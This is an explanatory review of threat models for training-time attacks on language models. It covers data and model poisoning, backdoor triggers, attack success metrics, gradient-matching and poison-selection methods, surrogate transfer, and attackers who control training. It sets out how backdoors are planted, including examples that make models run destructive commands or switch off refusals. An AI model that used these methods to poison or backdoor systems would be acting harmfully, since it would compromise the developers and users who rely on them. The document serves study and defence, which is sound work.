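# Threat models for training-time attacks on language models: white-box access and targeted poisoning

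## What training-time attacks are and what a threat model has to state

A large language model gets its behaviour from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the text the model produces fits a body of examples. A training-time attack changes how the finished model behaves by tampering with those examples, the training procedure, or the weights themselves. Jailbreaks and prompt injection instead leave the model unchanged and manipulate the text it receives in use. Training-time attacks predate large language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms.

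How worrying such an attack is depends on who could carry it out. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants, how much they can tamper with, and what the defender can see and do. An attack that works nine times in ten is more worrying if the attacker needs only a web page than if they need a login to the training cluster.

### The training stages and who can touch them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody reads that much text before training on it, and anyone who can publish online can try to get text into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways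 to do this at reasonable cost. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later downloaders receive. Others are periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an edit made just before a snapshot can be included even if it is soon reverted.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turns the text predictor into one that follows instructions. Developers collect prompts *x* with good responses *y*, and training minimises the average of −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to *y* given *x*. These pairs come from employees, contractors, public datasets and other AI models.

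Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score preferred responses above rejected ones, then train the language model to produce high-scoring text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. In both methods, whoever ranks the responses can alter the training data.

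Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Training reinforces the model's attempts that pass. Because the model generates the responses itself, an attacker has fewer ways to interfere. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) lists only two, through the prompts and through the rewards, but data from an earlier training stage also seems to be one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples that taught a model to call an outside tool under the attacker's control. They left the RL data, the reward and the training loop unaltered. After SFT the attack succeeded 0–0.2% of the time. During RL the tool returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts did, and the success rate rose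 to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out ones.

Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages of training are. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is usually private, curated and safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, though they add that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Those contractors were cutting corners rather than attacking the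 models, but a workforce that large makes it hard to call post-training data safe in general, even if the assumption is reasonable in an experiment meant to isolate pretraining.

A threat model also has to state where the poison enters and what training follows it, because later stages can weaken or restore an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each stage its own attack and its own budget. Their SFT poison worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts right after SFT, but on almost none after clean preference tuning. Poisoning the reward model's data had achieved little by itself, but when they combined it with the SFT poison, the attack came back. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, planted a behaviour in pretraining that held steady through clean preference tuning and RL.

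### An invented example, and how researchers score an attack

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs to build an assistant for questions about household appliances. Some of the pairs come from a freelance writer, who slips in 50 where the question ends "asking for my neighbour" and the answer recommends a kettle made by Corvane, an imaginary brand.

This is data poisoning, because the attacker only adds or alters training data and the victim runs the training. It would be model poisoning if the freelancer had trained the model, tampered with the procedure or the weights, and handed over the result. The planted habit of praising Corvane is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the phrase about the neighbour. The poisoning rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

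The main score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the intended behaviour appears. If the company later asks the model 200 new questions containing the phrase and 180 answers recommend Corvane, the attack success rate is 90%. Anyone checking that figure would want to ask the same questions of a model trained without the poison, because it might recommend Corvane 15% of the time anyway if Corvane makes good kettles.

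Clean performance is how well the model does without the trigger. If the poisoned assistant answers 81% of ordinary questions correctly and its clean twin 82%, the company will see nothing odd in its usual tests. Souly and colleagues also measure how precise the backdoor is, using near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given a phrase that resembles the trigger ("asking for my cousin", say).

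Attack success rates can't be compared across papers without checking how each paper counts a success. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model, but they let the model try each prompt 32 times and count a success if at least one attempt shows the behaviour. Under that rule, a behaviour that appears in 5% of independent attempts would score 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. They argue that a deployed model meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair for their case, a model that runs commands on a user's machine, but the rule would be a poor measure of an attack on product recommendations, such as which kettle to buy.

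### Four entries for the attacker, and a matching set for the defender

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Capability covers both what the attacker can reach and how much of it they can alter. It helps to list these separately, as control and budget, alongside goal and knowledge.

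Hu and colleagues specify all four precisely. Their attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the clean data, the training settings or how the developer will deploy the model. The attacker controls only some text documents, which land at random positions in the pretraining corpus. The goal is for the finished model to run a particular command when a trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. The budget is at most 0.1% of the corpus. In their experiments the corpus held 100 billion tokens, so even this small share allows up to 100 million tokens of poison.

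An attacker's knowledge and control are easy to confuse. Being able to read a model's weights does not let an attacker change them, and the freelancer can change training data without seeing the weights at all. The term "white-box access" blurs this distinction. For example, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe the position of an attacker who plants a backdoor during training.

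An attacker's goal consists of the behaviour the attacker wants and whatever must stay unchanged so that nobody notices. The threat model should also specify whether the attacker wants one particular output or would accept any damage.

When a paper gives its poisoning budget as a percentage, readers need to check what it is a percentage of. Sanderson and colleagues get a success rate of over 90% by poisoning 2% of the *refusal* examples, which teach the model to turn down harmful requests. The SFT set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 of these, so they poisoned 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set. A reader who compares this 2% with another paper's 2% of a whole training set could be off by a factor of five.

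Cinà and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access a defender may have: to the training data, including any poison, to a separate clean set that the defender trusts, to the training procedure, and to the model's weights. The appliance company has the data, the procedure and the weights, but it has a clean set only if its own staff wrote some of the pairs. Defence papers differ in which kinds of access they assume, and a defender with only one kind can't use a method that needs all four.

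### How NIST arranges the same material

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI. For generative systems, they list four attacker goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely, reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, as with the kettles. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, and misuse enablement gets around the owner's limits on the system's outputs. The same technique can serve different goals. For example, a backdoor can attack availability by making the model produce gibberish, or enable misuse by switching off its refusals.

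The capabilities, which correspond to control, differ between the two halves of the taxonomy:

| Capability | What it covers | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training samples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Change the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Source code control | Change the training code or its libraries | Yes | Not listed |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels | Yes | Not listed |
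| Testing data control | Alter the inputs of the deployed model | Yes | Not listed |
| Query access | Send inputs and read the outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that the model reads in use | Not listed | Yes |

Knowledge runs from white-box (full knowledge of the system) through gray-box to black-box (little or none).

The scheme works well as a common vocabulary, and its poisoning categories draw on the survey by Cinà and colleagues. It is less complete as a template for a threat model. It has no heading for the attacker's budget; an attacker with training data control holds "a subset" of the data, and the size of that subset is left to the individual paper. The list for generative models omits source code control, although editing a language model's training script is no less of a threat than editing a classifier's. In the half on predictive models,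 Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and testing data, since somebody has to insert the trigger. Hu and colleagues have since built a backdoor whose trigger is a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own machine supplies, so the attacker never touches the deployed system. The freelancer might not need to either, since some customers do ask on behalf of a neighbour.

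### Words that change meaning between papers

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that researchers disagree about what "poisoning" means. Some use the term only for attacks that alter data the victim then trains on, which Fendley and colleagues call data poisoning. Others also include model poisoning, where the attacker changes the training procedure, for example by using a new loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and gives the victim the finished model. Fendley and colleagues also note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use, so calling an attack data poisoning reveals little about how realistic it is.

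One common case falls between the definitions of data poisoning and model poisoning. An attacker can poison a dataset, run an ordinary fine-tuning job on it and publish the model. This is model poisoning, because the attacker ran the training, and the risk depends on who ran it. The training procedure is standard, as in data poisoning, but the victim never trains on the poisoned data or sees it.

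The term "stealth" is used even less consistently. Fendley and colleagues found authors using it for poison that is hard to detect, a small poisoning rate, undamaged performance on clean inputs, and "clean-label" attacks, in which a human checker would agree with every label. An attack can be stealthy in some of these senses and not others. The freelancer's 50 pairs are a small share of the data and leave ordinary answers alone, yet a search for repeated phrases would find them in seconds. Fendley and colleagues propose keeping two senses, input stealthiness for how well the poisoned data escapes detection and model stealthiness for how well the trained model does. Readers learn little from a claim that an attack is "stealthy" unless the author says which of the two they measured.

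### The same poison under two threat models

Two attacks can both mix the 50 Corvane pairs into 10,000, use ordinary fine-tuning, and have a 90% success rate. In the first, the freelancer supplies the pairs and the company trains the model. In the second, a stranger fine-tunes a model at home and publishes it on a model-sharing site as a free appliance assistant, which the company downloads.

| | Freelancer supplies data | Stranger publishes a model |
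|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The task, perhaps the base model | Everything about the training run |
| Control | The pairs they are paid to write | All data, code and weights until release; nothing afterwards |
| Goal | Corvane when the phrase appears, normal answers otherwise | The same |
| Budget | A share of the pairs they write | No fixed limit, as long as the model passes buyers' tests |
| Defender sees | The training data and the model | The model only |
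| Defender can | Filter the data, change the training, inspect or retrain the model | Inspect, retrain or reject the model |

The freelancer gets one attempt and can't observe the training. The company may drop the pairs, or follow SFT with a round of clean preference tuning, which was enough to stop SFT backdoors from working when Sanderson and colleagues tested them alone. The stranger can train the model, measure the success rate, add more poison if the rate is too low, and publish only when it is high enough. Cinà and colleagues note that a victim who receives a finished model never learns what data went into it, so the attacker mainly has to keep accuracy high enough to pass validation.

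*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes an attacker like the stranger, who has no control over the model after release, so the company is free to alter the weights or monitor the model's outputs. The stranger also needs somebody to pick this model over the alternatives. But nobody has to hire the stranger, and every company that downloads the model gets the backdoor. Paying a second person to read all 10,000 pairs would be a sensible precaution against the freelancer, but it would do nothing against the stranger, because the company has no pairs to read.

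## What the attacker knows: white-box knowledge and optimised poison

An attacker has white-box knowledge when they can read some or all of a model's architecture, weights, training data, data order and training settings. As the freelancer's case showed, read access doesn't necessarily come with the ability to change these things, and an attacker may be able to change the data without having read any of them.

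Some papers use a term for what the attacker knows, such as "black-box", to describe what the attacker can control. *ATAAT* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, calls its data-poisoning scenario "black-box" because the attacker cannot modify the training process. That attacker also doesn't know the victim's weights and works from a public image model instead, but this is a separate limit. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which concerns poisoned instruction-tuning data, lists the specific limits on its attacker, who can inject data but cannot modify the base model's weights, alter the training algorithm or control the order of the training data. An attacker under those limits could still have read the weights and the training code.

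### The parts of white-box knowledge

**Architecture** is the number and kind of layers in a network and how they connect. It is often the easiest part for an attacker to learn. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Winter Soldier* that developers of open models publish the architecture, and that closed models almost certainly use the same Transformer design with small changes.

The victim's finished **weights** don't exist yet when the attacker writes the poison, so the attacker can at most know the weights that training starts from. In fine-tuning, these may be the weights of a public model. In pretraining, they are random numbers, so the attacker has to train or download a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim.

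Knowing the **training data** can mean knowing what kind of data it is or having the data itself. The freelancer knows that the company is collecting questions about household appliances. Having the other 9,950 pairs would be far stronger knowledge, because the freelancer could then rehearse the company's training run.

**Hyperparameters** are the settings a developer picks before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples each step uses) and the number of passes over the data.

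**Data order** is the part an attacker is least likely to know, since developers usually shuffle the data at random. It can still determine whether an attack works. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) doubled the clean data around poison sets that had worked. When every training step used the whole dataset, so that order could not matter, the attack success rate fell to 0%. When the same data arrived in small random batches, the rate reached 71% on some random seeds. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't predict the outcome.

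**The tokenizer** determines which tokens the victim's model receives. Bouaziz and colleagues found that converting a token sequence to text and tokenizing it again often produced a different sequence, and they had to correct for this even though attacker and victim shared a tokenizer. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, so the attacker's token count must roughly match the victim's. The attacker can miscount slightly if the trigger is a minimum length, but not if it is an exact length.

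### One term, several meanings

A paper may use "white-box" to mean almost any selection from this list. The table compares *ATAAT* and *Pick Your Poison* with three other papers. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in image classifiers. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge or repair program code. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers.

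| Source | Term | What the attacker has or lacks | Reading or changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | White-box | Knows the architecture and the data distribution | Reading |
| Feng and colleagues | Grey-box | Knows the task and the kind of data, and can approximate the model family | Reading |
| Feng and colleagues | Black-box | Has no direct knowledge of the task, model or data | Reading |
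| Schwarzschild and colleagues | White-box | Holds the same pre-trained network that the victim builds on | Reading |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Black-box | Holds a network of a different architecture from the victim's | Reading |
| Muhamed and colleagues | White-box | Can read the victim model's parameters, activations and gradients | Reading |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Oracle-only | Sees only the score after a trial fine-tuning run | Reading |
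| Lee and colleagues | White-box | Has a surrogate with the victim's architecture, tokenization, settings and data | Reading |
| Lee and colleagues | Black-box | Has a surrogate that differs in architecture, in settings or in data | Reading |
| *ATAAT* | Black-box | Cannot modify the training process | Changing |

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not consistently rank attackers by how much they know. One of the black-box attackers in Lee and colleagues' study knows more than the white-box attacker in Feng and colleagues' study. The black-box attacker has the victim's exact architecture and settings and a quarter of the victim's training set, which for one task is more than 5,000 examples. The white-box attacker has the right architecture and a small dataset of their own from the same distribution.

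The oracle-only attacker is also easy to underrate. They never see the model's weights, but each trial run fine-tunes the victim's model on the victim's clean data plus the candidate poison. To do that, they must know the training recipe and have either the clean data or access to a service that will train on it.

### Why researchers assume a well-informed attacker

Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on military ciphers in 1883, cryptographers have held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The same reasoning applies to training. A developer who relies on keeping the architecture secret loses that protection once an employee talks or the company releases the weights.

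Another reason to study white-box attackers is that they are the worst case. An attacker can always ignore what they know, so a defence that stops every attack by a fully informed attacker with a given budget also stops every attack by a less informed one with the same budget. Proofs about poisoning usually start from a white-box attacker for this reason. Muhamed and colleagues argue that, in practice, a defender who tests only randomly chosen poison may badly underestimate what a careful attacker could do with the same number of examples.

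Lee and colleagues give a more modest reason for using a surrogate that matches the victim, which is that this is standard in research on choosing poison. It lets experimenters compare selection methods without the surrogate's errors affecting the results. That is a good reason to run the experiment this way, but it isn't evidence that real attackers have matching surrogates.

Papers sometimes conclude too much from the worst-case argument. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with full knowledge may succeed 90% or 2% of the time without it. Reading the weights also doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, a method that didn't read the model's internals outperformed the methods that did.

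### Choosing poison as a two-level problem

An attacker who can only supply data has one use for knowledge, which is to decide what data to supply. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey, describe this as an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Let *D* be the clean data, *P* the poison and θ the model's weights. Then the attacker wants to

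minimise *L*_adv(θ\*(*P*)) over every *P* that the budget allows,

where θ\*(*P*) = the θ that minimises *L*_train(θ; *D* ∪ *P*).

*L*_train is the ordinary training loss on clean and poisoned data together. *L*_adv is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the poison that will make the model behave as intended after the victim trains on it in the normal way. In the freelancer's case, *P* is the 50 pairs, and *L*_adv could be the average of −log π(*y*|*x*) over questions *x* that contain the phrase about the neighbour and answers *y* that recommend Corvane. The upper line represents the freelancer choosing *P*, and the lower line represents the company's training run.

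The lower line depends on every part of white-box knowledge. The clean data is *D*, and the architecture and tokenizer determine how *L*_train depends on the weights and the text. Training a neural network doesn't reach the exact minimum, so the starting weights, the hyperparameters and the data order determine which θ the company ends up with. An attacker who doesn't know one of these has to guess it, and then solves a slightly different problem from the real one.

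Solving even the known problem takes a lot of computation, because judging one candidate *P* requires a whole training run. Early attacks avoided this by targeting simple models. Goldblum and colleagues trace the approach to 2012, when Biggio and colleagues degraded support vector machines, classifiers whose training problem has an exact solution. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a small neural network by replacing the full training run with a few steps and working backwards through them. This used so much memory that they crafted one poison example at a time. MetaPoison, from 2020, applied the same idea to realistic image networks. It used many graphics processors to craft all the poison together against a collection of models at different stages of training, so that the poison would work at whatever stage the victim model trained on it.

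### Gradient matching

Gradient matching is a cheaper approximation. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Suppose the victim takes one step of size η on the poison, whose gradient is *g*_P. The new weights are

θ′ = θ − η *g*_P.

If the step is small, the attacker's loss after it is approximately

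*L*_adv(θ′) ≈ *L*_adv(θ) − η (*g*_adv · *g*_P),

where *g*_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The attacker's loss falls if that sum is positive. For a *g*_P of given length it falls most when both gradients point the same way. So the attacker drops the two-level problem and looks for poison that maximises the cosine of the angle between them:

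cos(*g*_adv, *g*_P) = (*g*_adv · *g*_P) / (‖*g*_adv‖ ‖*g*_P‖).

The cosine is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker wants examples that seem to have nothing to do with the goal but push the weights in nearly the same direction as training openly on it would. Witches' Brew, a 2020 attack, introduced this objective for targeted poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues report that it was the first attack to poison a particular prediction of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

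The shortcut has two weak points. It describes only one small training step, while the victim takes thousands. The attacker also has to compute both gradients at particular weights, which in practice are a surrogate model's. If the loss has a different shape around the victim's weights, the two gradients may no longer align.

Text is harder to optimise than images because an attacker can make a pixel slightly redder but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Attackers who optimise text have to search over blends of tokens and then convert the result back into real tokens.

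### Gradient matching in language-model pretraining

Bouaziz and colleagues tried this on language models that they pretrained from scratch. Their purpose was defensive, to let a dataset's owner, Alice, find out later whether Bob trained on her data. Alice invents a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and crafts poison whose gradient matches the one that training on this pair would produce. The secret prompt and response do not appear in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that somebody else could plant harmful behaviour in the same way.

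They used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. For each size they trained a clean surrogate, used it to craft poison, scattered repeated copies of the poison through the training data, and trained a new victim from a different random start on 5 or 10 billion tokens. In the main comparison the poison made up 0.003% of the tokens, or about 150,000 tokens for a victim trained on 5 billion.

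A secret token counts as a hit when it is among the model's ℓ most likely continuations, and the result is reported as the probability of getting that many hits by chance. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random one lands in the top 20 about once in 2,457 tries, and a few hits are very unlikely to happen by chance. On the victim model with 360 million weights, with four secrets of one token each, gradient matching reached 10⁻¹⁴. A cruder method, which scattered pairs of prompt and response tokens through random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best. By the binomial formula, the first figure requires three or four hits out of four and the second requires one. On the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability was about 10⁻⁵⁵ for gradient matching and roughly 10⁻³ for the cruder method. The gradient-matching results are very strong evidence that Bob used the data, but they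 are not attack success rates, because a token counts even if it is only the model's twentieth choice.

Writing the secret openly into the training data worked better than either method. The advantage of gradient matching was that it hid the secret, whereas Bob could block an openly planted one by stopping his model from repeating training text word for word. But the crafted poison reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier marked every piece of it as low quality, so a developer who filters pretraining data that way would have removed it all.

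In the paper's threat model, Alice knows only Bob's tokenizer and architecture. To craft the poison, however, Bouaziz and colleagues needed a clean model trained with similar hyperparameters and infrastructure, and they drew the data for all their models from the same two collections. They therefore tested an attacker who knew, or had correctly guessed, a good deal more than the threat model assumes.

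Infusion, a related method that uses gradient-based estimates to pick and alter existing training examples, also seems to have struggled with text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that it changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, and that its effects on language models faded with longer training.

### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker can also keep the wording of ordinary examples and choose which ones will carry the trigger, so none of the text has to read like gibberish. Muhamed and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with one of three backdoors: refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive command, or agreeing to harmful requests. They kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples they poisoned from a pool of 800 or 900. Attack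 success ranged from 3% to 80% across the three backdoors.

Finding a good set is hard because a pool of 900 examples contains about 10²¹ different sets of nine. The usual shortcut is an influence score, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each example would help the attack. One version is the cosine from gradient matching, applied to one example at a time. Muhamed and colleagues instead ran several hundred trial fine-tunings, trained a small text model to predict how well a set would do, and used it to pick a few sets for further trials. Their method, SAILS, uses the text of the poison but not the victim's weights.

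| Method | Reads the model's internals? | Trial runs | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average result | No | 1,500 | 24% |
| Random sets, best one found | No | 1,500 | 56% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 10 | 23% |
| Best influence score | Yes | 10 | 40% |
| Best influence score, more trials | Yes | 1,500 | 56% |
| SAILS | No | 1,500 | 77% |

Sets chosen by gradient cosine did no better than the average random set. With 1,500 trials each, the best influence score only matched testing random sets and keeping the most effective one.

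Influence scores perform poorly here partly because they add up each example's individual score, while examples work in combination. In the refusal test, a set built one example at a time through trial runs had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Combining the four examples that did best individually gave 49%, and using four copies of the single best gave 0%. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool for a smaller model from 900 examples to 50,000, one method found sets with higher influence scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%.

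The experiments behind the table are small training runs, in which the model trained for 50 epochs on two to five poisoned examples mixed with 100 or 200 clean ones. Each attack used the smallest number of poisoned examples at which it worked at all. Choosing those examples well should matter most when an attack barely works.

Lee and colleagues show that the advantage over random choice shrinks as the budget grows. Their main victim is CodeBERT, a fairly small model for program code, and one task is to detect defective code. The attacker wants the model to pass defective code that contains a trigger. Their method scores each candidate by how much masking the trigger changes the surrogate's support for the wrong answer, which favours examples where that support depends on the trigger. When the trigger was an inserted condition that is never true and the budget was 0.1% of the training set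 (21 examples), random choice succeeded 60.6% of the time and their method 70.7%. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer 56.7% of the time, so poisoning added about 4 and 14 points respectively. At a budget of 0.5%, random choice reached 92.9% and their method 97.3%.

### What the attacker loses when the surrogate is wrong

Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the best-known warning against trusting matched surrogates. They rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers, keeping as close as they could to the original set-ups, ran 100 trials of each, and got success rates of 92%, 88%, 86% and 69%. Then they changed one detail at a time. Feature collision, the attack with the 92% success rate, alters training images slightly so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of one image the attacker wants misclassified. Its success rate fell to 4% when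 the victim used ResNet-18, a more modern network than the one the attacker had used to craft the poison.

Training settings mattered about as much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the victim models with the optimiser most practitioners use and with routine random flips and crops of the training images, the success rate of feature collision dropped to 51% and those of the other three attacks to below 20%. The two attacks that use no trigger and aim at a single photograph also depended on knowing that photograph exactly. Flipping it left to right cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7% and that of the other attack from 88% to 40%.

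Witches' Brew transferred better, though it was also less effective against other architectures. Poison crafted on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against victims of that architecture, 25% against a second architecture and 8% against a third. An attacker can recover some of this loss by crafting the poison on several networks together. In a test with 250 poison images, this raised the success rate of feature collision from 17% to 69% against unfamiliar victims, but lowered it from 93% to 79% against the familiar one.

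Against that record, the transfer results for language and code models look surprisingly mild. Lee and colleagues crossed CodeBERT with CodeT5, a model of a different design, at a budget of 0.3%:

| Attack | Surrogate matches | Surrogate's architecture differs | The same attack without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, images, 250 poisons | 93% | 17% | None: the unaltered images are clean data |
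| Witches' Brew, images, 500 poisons | 45% | 25% and 8% | None, for the same reason |
| Selection, code, inserted condition | 93.5% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Selection, code, rewritten number | 67.8% | 64.8% | 60.4% |

The last column explains most of the difference. The two image attacks in the table use correctly labelled pictures without a trigger, so they depend entirely on the optimised alteration. If the surrogate leads to the wrong alteration, the attacker has only added some slightly noisy training data. Selection starts from poison that openly pairs a trigger with the attacker's answer. That poison works to some extent whichever examples carry it, so a bad surrogate can remove the improvement from selection but usually doesn't make the attack fail.

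Compared with the gain over random choice, the loss in Lee and colleagues' study is more significant than "at most 3.0 points" suggests. On the rewritten-number trigger, where the attacker replaces a number in the code with an equivalent expression, the matched surrogate beat random choice by 7.4 points, and using the wrong architecture reduced that gain by 3 points. Using the wrong learning rate and batch size reduced it by 3.3 points. A surrogate trained on only a quarter of the victim's data reached 78.0%, higher than the matched one, which Lee and colleagues do not explain. The figure for random choice averages five runs and the others average three, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 6 points on this trigger, so none of these differences is strong evidence on its own.

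Muhamed and colleagues found less consistent results. They chose poison sets on Llama-3-8B and tried them, unchanged, on nine other models. Their best set out of ten beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four for the command backdoor. Their method transferred better to larger training runs of the same model. They trained the predictor on smaller runs, with fewer examples and fewer passes, then used it to choose poison for the larger ones. The chosen poison reached 80%, 69% and 58% on the three backdoors, while random sets averaged 20%, 29% and 34%. An attacker who knows the model can apparently choose effective poison even when wrong about the scale of the training run.

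Bouaziz and colleagues also tested surrogates of the wrong size, and report that poison crafted on larger models works better on smaller ones. For the 135-million-weight victim, surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights gave chance probabilities of 8.13 × 10⁻⁴, 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.37 × 10⁻¹¹. These widely spread values are what the binomial formula gives for one, two and three hits out of four secrets, so the evidence here that a bigger surrogate beats a matching one is only two extra hits. All three models also share a tokenizer and a design, and Bouaziz and colleagues say they cannot promise transfer to a different tokenizer.

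### When plain poison text is enough

Knowledge of the model helps most when an attacker can place very few examples, must keep the intended behaviour out of the training data, or wants to change the response to a single input without a trigger. Feature collision and Witches' Brew are attacks of the last type. An attacker who uses a trigger doesn't need to know the exact future input, because they choose in advance the trigger it will contain. They still need to know the model if they also keep the trigger out of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested one image attack that hides its trigger this way, and its success rate fell from 69% to 2% against an unfamiliar architecture.

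An attacker who can place enough examples and show the behaviour openly needs only ordinary text. Wen and colleagues needed as few as 90 poisoned samples for their length-based backdoor, with no access to the model's parameters. Their attacker knows the format of the fine-tuning data and has a tokenizer close to the victim's, both of which are public for many open-weight models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that hides the behaviour and works whichever model the victim trains on the data. Concealment therefore does not always require knowing the victim's model, though it did for Alice.

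For language models, this makes secrecy about the architecture or weights a weak defence against data poisoning. Private clean data and restricted access to fine-tuning might slow down an attacker who wants to test poison in advance, but perhaps not by much. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that their trial runs cost roughly $75 to $150, and they chose effective poison for Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, through a fine-tuning service that gave them no access to the model's internals. Two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave a 72% success rate, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

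The freelancer has 50 pairs and a phrase that customers rarely use, so knowing which model the company fine-tunes would probably help little. If the freelancer were limited to three pairs, there would be good reason to find out.

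## What the attacker controls: training code, weights and released models

The freelancer can only supply text and hope that the company's training run produces the intended behavior, whereas an attacker with training control can change the code, the loss, the data mixture or the weights.

The poisoning budget does little to limit such an attacker. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, an early study of backdoors in downloadable language models, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) put triggers into half the examples in their poisoning set, which the victim never sees.

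The attacker can also alter the loss. Ordinary training raises the probability of whatever text is in the dataset. With a different loss, the attacker can lower the probability of chosen text, or favour weights in which the backdoor will survive later training.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers by optimising a trigger and adding carefully chosen random numbers to some weights in the last layers.

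Finally, the attacker can test the result before release. When Choudhary and colleagues attacked one type of network trained to recognise traffic signs, the success rate averaged 61% across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 29 points. They note that an attacker can screen out unfavourable seeds in advance with little effort.

### Who has training control, and what they lose at handover

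A contractor may control anything from a few pairs of text to the whole training run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell that change to applicants. The backdoored model would still pass the bank's accuracy tests on held-out applications. After delivery, the firm can no longer alter the model, but it still knows the bank's task and data, and the applicants who buy the change still choose what to write on the form.

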